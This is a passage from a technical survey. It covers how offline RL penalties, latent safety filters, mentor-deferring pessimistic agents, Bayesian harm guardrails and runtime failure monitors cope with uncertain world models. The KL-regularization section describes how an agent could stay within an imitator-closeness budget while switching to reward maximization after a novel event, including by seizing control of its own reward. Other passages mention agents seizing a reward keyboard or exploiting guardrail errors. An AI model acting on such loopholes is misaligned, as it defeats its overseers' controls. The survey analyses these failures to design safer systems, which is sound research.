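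This construction is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method equivalent to planning with such an absorbing state, but gives that state a reward of zero instead of a large penalty. A reward of zero deters an agent only if it can expect positive total reward elsewhere. In a task where every step is penalized for the fuel or time it uses, an agent might prefer to end the run by entering the absorbing state.

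### When reward can outbid the penalty

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes MOReL and MOPO as similar algorithms, apart from this choice between cutting off unknown actions and penalizing them. The choice matters when a plan's predicted reward is large. With λ = 5, plan B beats plan C again if B's score exceeds 21.8, whereas a rule that discards every plan with a predicted breach rejects B whatever its score.

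HALT falls between the two. An agent in HALT receives the worst possible reward forever, so entering the unknown region is attractive only if every alternative is almost as bad. This depends on R_max being the largest reward available.

A planner isn't always wrong to choose a plan whose predicted reward outweighs its uncertainty penalty. If *u* bounds the model's error, the penalized score is a lower bound on the plan's actual reward, and a plan with a higher lower bound may well be worth choosing. But *u* is usually an estimate, and a planner that searches for high scores will find plans for which the estimate is too low. The score may also leave out what the safety specification protects. The plant should not supply cloudy water however much it saves on chemicals, so a prohibition suits that requirement better than a penalty.

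An advantage of the penalty, according to Yu and colleagues, is that an agent can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. A penalty also adds up over time, which can help or hurt. Ignoring discounting, 100 steps with *u* = 0.01 incur the same total penalty as one step with *u* = 1, though the model's prediction for that one step may be no better than a guess. A limit of 0.1 on each step would allow the first plan and reject the second, but it would also reject a plan with a single step at 0.11, however good the plan was otherwise.

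### The edge-of-reach problem

If penalties help by keeping agents away from model errors, an agent with a perfect model shouldn't need them. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself. This removed all model error and uncertainty, so every penalty fell to zero. The table gives some of their results for MOBILE, a leading penalty method, and RAVL, the alternative they propose. A score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy.

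| Robot and records | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The cause is a shortcut in training. To stop errors from building up, these methods imagine only short runs of *k* steps, each starting from a recorded state. The agent learns a value function Q, which estimates the total future reward, through repeated updates of the form

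Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Some states lie so far from the recorded data that the agent can reach them only on the last step of a run. Such a state appears in the updates as *s*′ but never as *s*, so the agent uses its estimated value without ever correcting it. Since the agent favors actions with high estimated values, it learns to head for whichever of these states it overrates most, and the overestimate spreads to the states that lead to it.

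Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a simple two-dimensional task. Supplying the correct values at the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely. On the standard benchmark, errors in the predicted rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the runaway values, but the rewards stayed below 10.

Penalties reduce the edge-of-reach problem incidentally, because uncertainty about the dynamics and the chance that a state is at the edge of reach both tend to grow with distance from the recorded data. RAVL addresses the cause directly by training several value functions and using the lowest of their estimates, which differ most at states whose values are never updated.

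High benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that penalties protect against a wrong model. The proof for MOPO still holds, but it assumes the agent finds the best policy over full-length runs in the penalized model, and training on truncated runs doesn't find that policy. A planner that scores complete plans, like the one at the water plant, has no edge-of-reach states, though it can still exploit the model's errors. Sims and colleagues point out that models for the usual benchmarks are highly accurate, so model error may matter more elsewhere.

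Later work has tried to do without the penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained an agent called NEUBAY to do well on average across 100 learned models. NEUBAY uses disagreement between the models only to stop an imagined run, when they disagree more than they do anywhere in the records. The runs often lasted hundreds of steps. When they were stopped at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the records instead, the average score on 12 standard datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, as the agent severely overestimated its future rewards.

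The best penalty-based or otherwise conservative method averaged 83.6 on the same datasets. On maze tasks, NEUBAY was much further behind, with 28.8 compared with 64.9. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY made little difference at λ = 0.2, where the average was 80.4, but lowered the average to 73.1 at λ = 1 and 57.4 at λ = 5. The effect varied widely between datasets, and on one of them a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Wang and colleagues still list MOPO as a representative defense against errors in a model's dynamics.

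These scores measure average reward in simulations, where a fall harms nobody. NEUBAY does well partly because it tries unfamiliar actions after deployment to find out which of its models is right. Ni and colleagues tuned some settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is common in this field. Their results show that an agent can earn high rewards without pessimism, but these benchmarks weren't built to measure how well an agent avoids the rare disasters that a safeguard has to prevent.

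### Filters that override an action

MOReL's HALT state exists only inside the model. A robot trained with MOReL has learned to avoid unfamiliar states, but HALT can't stop the robot if it enters one anyway. A safety filter checks each action that a policy or human operator proposes while the system is running, and replaces dangerous actions with ones from a backup policy, a controller designed to keep the system safe.

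Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built such a filter, called UNISafe, for robots that work from camera images. The world model compresses each image into a latent state *z*, a list of numbers, and predicts the next one. A classifier ℓ(z) is negative if the state is a known failure, such as a collapsed tower of blocks, and positive otherwise. The filter then computes a safety value

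V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where *z*′ is the predicted next state. The minimum carries a future failure back to the states that lead to it, and the maximum assumes that the robot tries its best to escape. A negative V therefore indicates that the robot can no longer avoid failure, according to the model. This calculation is called reachability analysis.

UNISafe changes only the definition of failure. It replaces ℓ(z) with the smaller of ℓ(z) and a positive multiple of ε − *u*, where *u* is the disagreement within an ensemble after removing the randomness that its members predict. Any transition with *u* above the threshold ε then counts as a failure, and the same calculation finds the states from which the robot can't avoid failure. One test task shows why this is better than checking *u* alone. A simulated car moves at 1 meter per second and turns by at most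 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 meters. If it is driving straight toward the edge of the familiar region, it has to start turning at least 0.8 meters away, where *u* may still be low.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε. Suppose the engineers hold out 99 familiar trajectories, record the 95th percentile of *u* within each one, and set ε to the 95th smallest of these 99 numbers. Then *u* has at least a 95% chance of staying below ε for at least 95% of the steps in a new trajectory from the same source. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how often a dangerous, unfamiliar transition falls below the threshold.

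In the first test with the car, the training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. The filter still recognized 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When the threshold was raised by 0.3, it recognized only 43% of the unsafe states, so the filter depends heavily on a well-calibrated threshold.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each method from 1,000 random starting conditions. LatentSafe is an earlier filter that covers only known failures. The last row uses a cruder uncertainty estimate that doesn't separate ignorance from randomness.

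| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, cruder estimate | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy and raised its success rate. The version that did not separate ignorance from randomness failed about as often but left far more attempts unfinished, so the separation mainly reduced needless intervention. Seo and colleagues also tested two filters that were trained to be generally pessimistic about unfamiliar actions but had no estimate of uncertainty, and these failed in 33% and 41% of attempts. On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the team replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than LatentSafe did.

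A failure rate of 20% is still high for a safeguard. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the whole filter, and that a model can also be wrong about familiar situations. The backup policy also learned inside the world model, so if the model is wrong about how blocks slide, the backup may fail for the same reason as the original action.

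Newer filters make some of these fixed choices adjustable. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what the robot must avoid by supplying an image at run time. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation and builds a set of plausible errors from the differences. Its filter uses the lowest safety value across that set, so it becomes more cautious after the model has made large errors.

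### What a filter cannot tell apart

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) calibrates a filter on dangerous actions instead of familiar ones. An action is a hazard if the backup policy can't recover from its result. A trained classifier gives each action a danger score, and the filter rejects any action whose score reaches a threshold. If the threshold is the fifth smallest score among 99 known hazards, the filter accepts a new hazard with a probability of at most 5%.

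This suits a safeguard better than a limit on false alarms does, but it requires records of real hazards, and any new hazard must be exchangeable with the recorded ones. The limit therefore doesn't cover new kinds of hazard or the different hazards a retrained planner may encounter.

Even a well-calibrated filter can use only the information that the latent state retains. In one of Mootz and colleagues' examples, a robot pushes a ball in two scenes that differ only in the position of a block, and the same push is hazardous in one scene but safe in the other. If the world model's encoder discards the block's position, both scenes have the same latent state, so the filter can refuse the hazardous push only by refusing the safe one too.

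To measure this, Mootz and colleagues divide the latent states and actions into cells of similar cases. A latent state's overlap is the share of safe recorded actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. If 200 of 1,000 safe actions lie in such cells, the overlap is 20%. To refuse every recorded hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse at least those 200 safe actions. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, but it can't separate two cases with identical latent states.

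Mootz and colleagues compared three safety filter designs on a visual navigation task, with the same planner and the same limit on accepted hazards. The first trained a classifier on the planner's latent state, and the second added safety labels to the training of the world model. The third gave the filter its own encoder, trained only on safety labels. This third design had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. A separate encoder can recover details that the world model's encoder discards, but only if they are visible in the camera image.

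## Deferring to a human when plausible models disagree

A human mentor doesn't share the world model's errors, whereas a backup policy trained inside that model may. But no human can approve every action, so the system needs a rule for when to ask. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove guarantees for such a rule in an idealized agent that considers many world models at once.

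### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The agent starts with a countable list of world models and a prior probability for each. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation, then keeps the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share β. Call this set M_β. Let V_ν(π) be the discounted total reward that policy π would earn if model ν were true, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent plans with

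π^β = argmax over π, min over ν in M_β, of V_ν(π)

This is the maximin rule, applied to a set of models that depends on β and the evidence so far. Raising β adds less probable models to the set, which makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose the water plant's agent has three models and must choose between the routine dose and a new one. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Posterior probability | Value of routine dose | Value of new dose |
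|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximized expected value would pick the new dose, which is worth about 0.77 on average, compared with 0.60 for the routine dose. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps models 1 and 2 and also picks the new dose, which is worth 0.7 in the worst case. With β = 0.98, the agent must also keep model 3, which lowers the new dose's worst case to 0, so it picks the routine dose.

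Before each action, the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose instead. Besides its world models, it keeps a list of hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its current beliefs and computes X, the value of following that mentor in that world. It also computes Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and draws a random positive number Z, for example, uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent defers if X > Y + Z or if Y = 0.

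With β = 0.98, Y is 0.5 in the example. If the agent draws model 1 and a mentor who would use the new dose, X is 0.8, so the agent asks if Z is below 0.3, which has a 15% chance. The agent therefore asks more often when the mentor might do much better, and always asks when every option's worst case is zero.

### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event E is any set of histories that each end with an action, and E happens when the agent's history, together with its next action, belongs to that set. Let μ be the true world model and w(μ) its prior probability. With probability at least

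1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

the agent never causes E for the first time during its whole lifetime. If E does happen, the mentor chose the action that caused it. The constant c_E is positive and depends on E.

The designers don't have to describe E to the agent or even know what it is. The proof uses a pessimistic world model from among the agent's hypotheses. Let μ_E be a world model that is identical to μ until E happens and gives a reward of zero forever afterwards. If the agent's set of hypotheses is rich enough, it includes μ_E with prior probability c_E w(μ).

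Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their probabilities. The models outside M_β have a combined probability below 1 − β, so μ_E must be inside M_β if its own probability is above 1 − β. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent finds another policy with a positive worst case or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

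The argument fails only if misleading observations lower the probability of μ so far that μ_E drops out of the set. This is unlikely when μ is true, because the inverse of μ's posterior probability doesn't rise in expectation. A standard inequality for such processes then implies that the posterior has at most a 1/*c* chance of ever falling to w(μ)/*c* or below. Setting *c* = c_E w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the theorem.

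The theorem gives a useful guarantee only when β is very close to 1. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and c_E = 0.001. Their product is 0.00001, so limiting the chance of failure to 1% requires 1 − β to be at most one in ten million. With β = 0.99, the formula's lower bound on the probability is −999, which guarantees nothing.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because under a prior that halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its program, c_E = 0.001 corresponds to an event that adds only about ten bits. An event that adds 100 bits would have a c_E of about 10⁻³⁰. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start would raise the probability of μ before the agent takes over. But this can't raise c_E, because the mentor's actions don't distinguish μ from μ_E unless the mentor causes E.

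The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- **Realizability.** The agent's list must contain the true world model. Cohen and Hutter let it contain every model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory, and assume that the real world is one of them.
- **A decidable event.** A program must be able to tell from the history and the next action whether E is happening, also within set limits. "This action will probably kill everyone eventually" is an event in this sense, but recognizing it may take more computation than the limits allow.
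- **A trusted mentor.** The theorem does not restrict what the mentor does, and once the mentor has caused E, it no longer protects against E. The designers must trust the mentor not to cause a disaster, but the mentor doesn't have to recognize danger in somebody else's plan, which can be harder.
- **Unlimited computation.** The agent has to update and compare a vast number of models and plan against the worst of them.

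Cohen (posting as michaelcohen, 2020) suspects that a much lower β would prevent some disasters in practice. In his example, operators type in the agent's reward. One model predicts that the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another that it depends only on which keys are pressed. Seizing the keyboard is the best plan under the second model but would earn little under the first, because it would upset the operators. An agent that keeps both models would therefore leave the keyboard alone, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent might seize it to find out which model was right. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and ask for more rigor before anyone relies on it.

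### Matching the mentor

An agent that deferred forever would satisfy the precedent theorem but be useless. Cohen and Hutter assume that their agent's lists contain both the true world model and the mentor's policy. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the chance that it defers tends to zero.

The models that remain probable come to predict the consequences of the agent's actions correctly, so the agent's worst-case estimate of its policy's value approaches the real value. If the mentor's policy still looks better, the agent keeps deferring some of the time. It then sees what the mentor's actions lead to, and either learns that they aren't better or learns to do as well by itself.

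The agent can also surpass the mentor. Suppose a mentor tosses a fair coin at every step, and the reward is 1 for heads and ½ for tails. The mentor earns ¾ on average. If the agent can choose heads or tails itself, it will choose heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β, so even a high β does not turn the agent into a copy of its mentor.

Both results hold only in the limit. A deferral probability that tends to zero doesn't imply a finite number of questions. If the probability at step *t* were 1/*t*, the expected number would reach about 14 after a million steps and keep growing without limit. Cohen and Hutter explain that finite regret bounds are impossible in general environments because these can contain traps.

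The more practical worry is that a safe agent might do very little. If 1 − β is one in ten million, the agent must consider every model with at least that probability, and almost any new plan may look terrible under at least one of them. michaelcohen acknowledges that an agent cautious enough to be safe may never become much better than a human. Rohin Shah, commenting on the same post, doubts that a method with no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

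### Bounding the probability of harm

The search for a plausible but pessimistic model can also be used to check a separate agent's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that estimates an upper limit on the probability of harm and rejects an action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Harm is treated as a yes-or-no event, and each hypothesis, called a theory in the paper, gives a probability for it. The table gives an invented example for one proposed action.

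| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, 0.035. A guardrail that used this average with a threshold of 0.1 would accept the action.

The first of two bounds on the risk is the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. Here that is theory 2, which gives a bound of 0.20, so the guardrail would reject the action. The method requires observations to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, in which case the true theory eventually becomes and remains the most probable. From then on, any theory with a larger product than the true one must have a higher probability of harm, because its posterior probability is no larger. The bound is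 therefore at least as high as the real risk.

If theory 3 is true in the example, the real risk is 0.50, so the estimate of 0.20 is too low. The theorem allows this because it applies only after enough observations, and it gives no general formula for how many are enough.

An agent's choices usually affect what it observes, so its observations are rarely independent. The second bound doesn't require them to be. It includes every theory whose posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones, and equals the highest probability of harm among the included theories. In the example, α = 0.05 excludes theory 3 and gives a bound of 0.20, while α = 0.01 includes it and gives 0.50. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound never falls below the real risk, however long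 the system runs.

The proof limits how far the true theory's probability can fall, as in the precedent theorem. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, keeping the chance of failure to 1% requires α to be below 0.0001. The pessimistic agent needed a cutoff a thousand times smaller because its bound has an extra factor, c_E = 0.001. The harm bound doesn't have that factor, but it requires every theory to include harm as a variable, whereas the pessimistic agent needs no description of the event it avoids.

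Even with that variable, the data may not determine what harm means. One theory can define harm as real damage and another as recorded damage, yet both can make the same predictions until the recording system fails, so correct records can't distinguish them. If α is small enough, the guardrail will probably keep both theories, so it can reject a first attempt to tamper with the records if the real-damage theory counts tampering as harm.

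Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward depends on which of 1,024 possible rules is true. The agent starts out treating all the rules as equally likely. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game, so the options with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Each game lasts at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

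With α near 1, the second guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were common. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. With large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off between safety and reward but no clear advantage over averaging. The test conditions were also favorable, since the true rule was always on the list and a computer could calculate all the probabilities exactly.

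A common objection is that the paper assumes the hard part is already solved. One of its co-authors agrees in a forum post, *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?* (2024), that building the Bayesian "oracle" is harder than choosing a cautious rule for using it. The post describes the goal as a safety case that includes proofs, which is less than a formal proof of safety. The paper warns that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful, and suggests that a mentor demonstrating harmless behavior could help. It also raises the question of how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the guardrail's estimates.

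Realizability is again the most doubtful assumption. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its ban on text written with language models, argues that checking this assumption would require the same knowledge of the world that the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. This is sound for open-ended settings, but the draft exaggerates in claiming that nothing remains if the true theory is missing. Even then, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. However, these theories are closest on the kind of data already collected, and may badly underestimate the risk of an unfamiliar action.

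Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make this limit explicit in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a predictor to approximate Bayesian probabilities without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer or action if its predicted effect is to raise the probability of harm too much compared with abstaining. The safety argument is relative to the Bayesian posterior, not the real world, and does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

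### Limiting the number of questions

An operator who has to supply a mentor needs to know roughly how many questions to expect. The "knows what it knows" learning framework, from 2008, addresses this for prediction. The learner must either make an accurate prediction or output "I don't know", and the framework limits how often it may do the latter.

The simplest case is a finite list of deterministic models, one of which is true. The learner predicts only when all the remaining models agree. When they disagree, it asks for the answer and discards every model that got it wrong. Each question eliminates at least one model, so a list of 1,000 needs at most 999 questions. A learner that followed the majority without asking would make at most nine mistakes, because each mistake would eliminate at least half the remaining models. Avoiding those nine mistakes can therefore require hundreds of questions.

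Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) applies the idea to actions with lasting consequences. According to Cohen and Hutter, it gives a regret bound for an agent in a Markov decision process that may contain traps, provided the agent has an expert mentor and a finite list of models that includes the true one. A mentor who knows the right first move would also solve the heaven and hell problem described earlier.

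Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that has no list of world models. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who then shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

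An average regret of 0.01 per step may be low, but an agent with a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster at each step would almost certainly cause one within 10,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore set a much stricter goal than low average regret. They require the total gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe to approach zero, while the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help also approaches zero.

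In place of a world model, they assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar inputs. If π_m(x) is the mentor's action for input *x* and μ_t gives the payoff, then for some constant *L*

|μ_t(x, π_m(x)) − μ_t(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Suppose the water plant's mentor chose a dose at 12 degrees, and the water is now at 12.5. If *L* = 0.002 per degree, repeating that dose lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001 compared with the mentor's choice at 12.5 degrees. That loss is small for one day, but 1,000 such days could bring the risk of catastrophe to about 63%, so the agent has to ask the mentor again as conditions change.

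The assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. Limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be avoids this result. Their algorithm achieves both goals if the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and has finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make.

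Some simple classes fail this test. "Add more coagulant whenever the turbidity exceeds some cutoff" has infinite Littlestone dimension if the cutoff can be any number in a range, because an adversary can keep choosing turbidity values closer and closer to it. The algorithm still works for such a class if the inputs are random enough not to concentrate around the cutoff.

Plaut and colleagues therefore apply the realizability assumption to the mentor instead of the world. This is an improvement because a mentor's rules for running a plant are usually simpler than the river and the machinery. But the mentor may also use information that the agent doesn't receive, such as a smell or the sound of a pump. The mentor's choices are then not a function of the agent's inputs, and the guarantee no longer applies.

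### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Designers could try to avoid most questions to the mentor by training a model to imitate the mentor and penalizing the agent for departing from that model's behavior. Language model developers do something similar when they fine-tune a model for reward but penalize large changes from a base model that only predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this approach can fail in unfamiliar situations, even with an ideal Bayesian imitator.

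The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent's policy π and an imitator ξ, it is

KL(π‖ξ) = E_π[ log( π(actions) / ξ(actions) ) ]

With logarithms to base 2, the penalty measures how many bits of evidence an observer watching the agent would expect to get that the agent, not the imitator, chose the actions. It is large when the agent often takes actions that the imitator would be very unlikely to take.

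An imitator can closely match a human mentor and still give some probability to actions the mentor would never take. Suppose the mentor would never switch off an alarm, but an imitator with limited data gives this a 1% chance. The divergence of the mentor's policy from the imitator's is only about 0.015 bits. An agent that copies the imitator, switching off the alarm 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the mentor.

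Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general version. Their imitator treats every computable policy as a hypothesis about the mentor, and halves the prior probability for each extra bit in the policy's program. Every such policy has a counterpart that behaves identically until some event E first happens and then pursues nearly maximal reward. The counterpart's program needs Δ extra bits to describe E, the reward function, the target reward and a search for a policy that achieves it. No data from before E can distinguish the two policies, so the imitator keeps at least a share 2^−Δ of its probability on a mentor who will start maximizing reward after E.

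An agent can therefore wait for E, maximize reward from then on, and diverge from the imitator by at most Δ bits. If Δ = 20, the imitator gives this behavior a probability of about one in a million, but the penalty totals only 20 bits. A limit of 0.01 bits per step over 10,000 steps allows 100 bits. Continuing for longer doesn't raise the bound, because each further action increases the probability that the imitator assigns to the reward-maximizing hypothesis. This matters if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent might obtain it by taking control of its own reward.

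The proof is similar to the one for the pessimistic agent. Both use a hypothesis that agrees with the truth until E and keeps a small, fixed share of the probability. The pessimistic agent avoids E because one plausible model predicts disaster afterwards, while the agent with the KL penalty can exploit E because the imitator assigns some probability to the mentor behaving badly afterwards.

More training data helps very little. Simple new events become rarer with experience, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Other measures of closeness can be worse. For instance, a 1% limit on total variation distance would let an agent behave disastrously 1% of the time,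 even if the imitation it must stay close to were perfect.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with Mixtral-8x7B as the base model. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviors, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The experiment supports the claim that imitators tend not to rule out simple behaviors, but it doesn't show that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in practice.

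Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator would ask the mentor for help when it was uncertain what the mentor would do, instead of spreading its probability over actions the mentor might never take. In theory this removes the loophole, but an exact version would need too much computation to run, and they had no way to test it.

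## Checking at run time whether the world still fits the model

A system that is designed to request help when its models disagree won't do so when they are all wrong in the same way. At the water plant, all five versions of the model predict a turbidity of about 0.3 NTU at a dose of 30. If the supplier starts delivering a weaker coagulant, the five will still agree and the estimated uncertainty will stay low. But readings from the plant's turbidity meter will soon differ from the predictions.

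### Uncertainty before acting and surprise afterwards

A system can compute the uncertainty of its forecast before acting, but it can measure surprise, the mismatch between the forecast and what the sensors then record, only afterward. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* that a model's uncertainty shows how confident its forecast is, not whether events matched what the model had learned. The forecast for a fair coin toss is uncertain, but neither result would be surprising. With the weak coagulant, the model makes a confident forecast and the result is surprising.

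To measure surprise, engineers need to know how large the model's errors usually are. Suppose the plant measures turbidity every hour, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 NTU. The standardized error at hour *t* is

z_t = (measured − predicted) / 0.02

The simplest rule raises an alarm when a single *z* exceeds 3. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, test adds up the errors instead:

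S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

The test starts the running sum *S* at zero and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. While the model is right, subtracting 0.5 from each error keeps the sum near zero, but a lasting error makes it climb. For example, errors of 0.4, 1.5, 0.9, 2.1, 1.3 and 1.9 give sums of 0, 1.0, 1.4, 3.0, 3.8 and 5.2. With *h* = 5, the sixth reading triggers an alarm, though no single error came near 3.

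The table gives approximate averages for a fault that raises turbidity by 0.02 NTU, or one standard deviation.

| Rule | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 5 days | 6 hours |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 14 days | 8 hours |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 39 days | 10 hours |
| Single reading above 3 | 31 days | 44 hours |

Each extra unit of *h* makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds about two hours of delay. The CUSUM test with *h* = 5 raises fewer false alarms than the single-reading rule and detects a small, lasting fault sooner. But if turbidity suddenly jumps by 0.1 NTU, the single-reading rule will almost certainly catch it at once, while the CUSUM test will usually need two readings. The plant could use both rules, but it would then get more false alarms.

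### Detection rates in recent experiments

Robot monitors face the same trade-off. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines an ideal monitor as one that raises few false alarms and detects failures early. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only after its score stays above a threshold for several consecutive frames, so that one noisy frame can't trigger it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two warning signs, unfamiliar camera images and erratic actions. Its monitor still predicted 91% of failures when it required both signs. Raising an alarm on either sign gave earlier warnings but more false alarms, which the paper suggests may be worthwhile where a failure could endanger people.

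To test surprise directly, Huang and colleagues trained a world model only on successful demonstrations of four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle or pulling back tissue. Given recent images and the robot's commands, the model learns which images are likely to follow a few steps later. It does this by learning to transform random noise into a compressed version of the later image. To score a real image, the monitor runs the transformation backwards and measures how far the result lies from the center of the noise distribution. The alarm threshold comes from the highest scores in a set of successful runs.

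Using the robot's wrist camera, the monitor detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. Across four training runs from random starting points, the detection rate averaged 93.4% and the false alarm rate 4.7%. When the monitor detected a failure, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began.

These are good results, but they come from simulations and a laboratory robot. The researchers also caused 230 of the 320 failures themselves, by moving objects, freezing the camera or opening the gripper, so the detection rate mostly reflects failures they had thought of. The statistical guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

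An early alarm is useful only if something can still be done. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot at regular intervals and restarted it from those points 128,340 times. In one setting, only 14 of the robot's 66 failures included a moment from which simply continuing had an estimated 50% or better chance of success. Adding a fixed recovery maneuver, in which the robot paused and pulled back its arm, raised this to 34. In some other settings, the maneuver made recovery less likely.

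They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if every alarm stops the robot and starts the task again. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures the monitor catches, *s* the average saving from stopping a failed run early, and *c* the average cost of a false alarm. In simplified form, the highest affordable rate of false alarms in successful runs is

f* = (p / (1 − p)) × d × s / c

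In the tests, this was only 2.0% to 3.3%, even for an ideal monitor that recognized every failure immediately. In 15 comparisons, no real monitor showed a benefit over never intervening.

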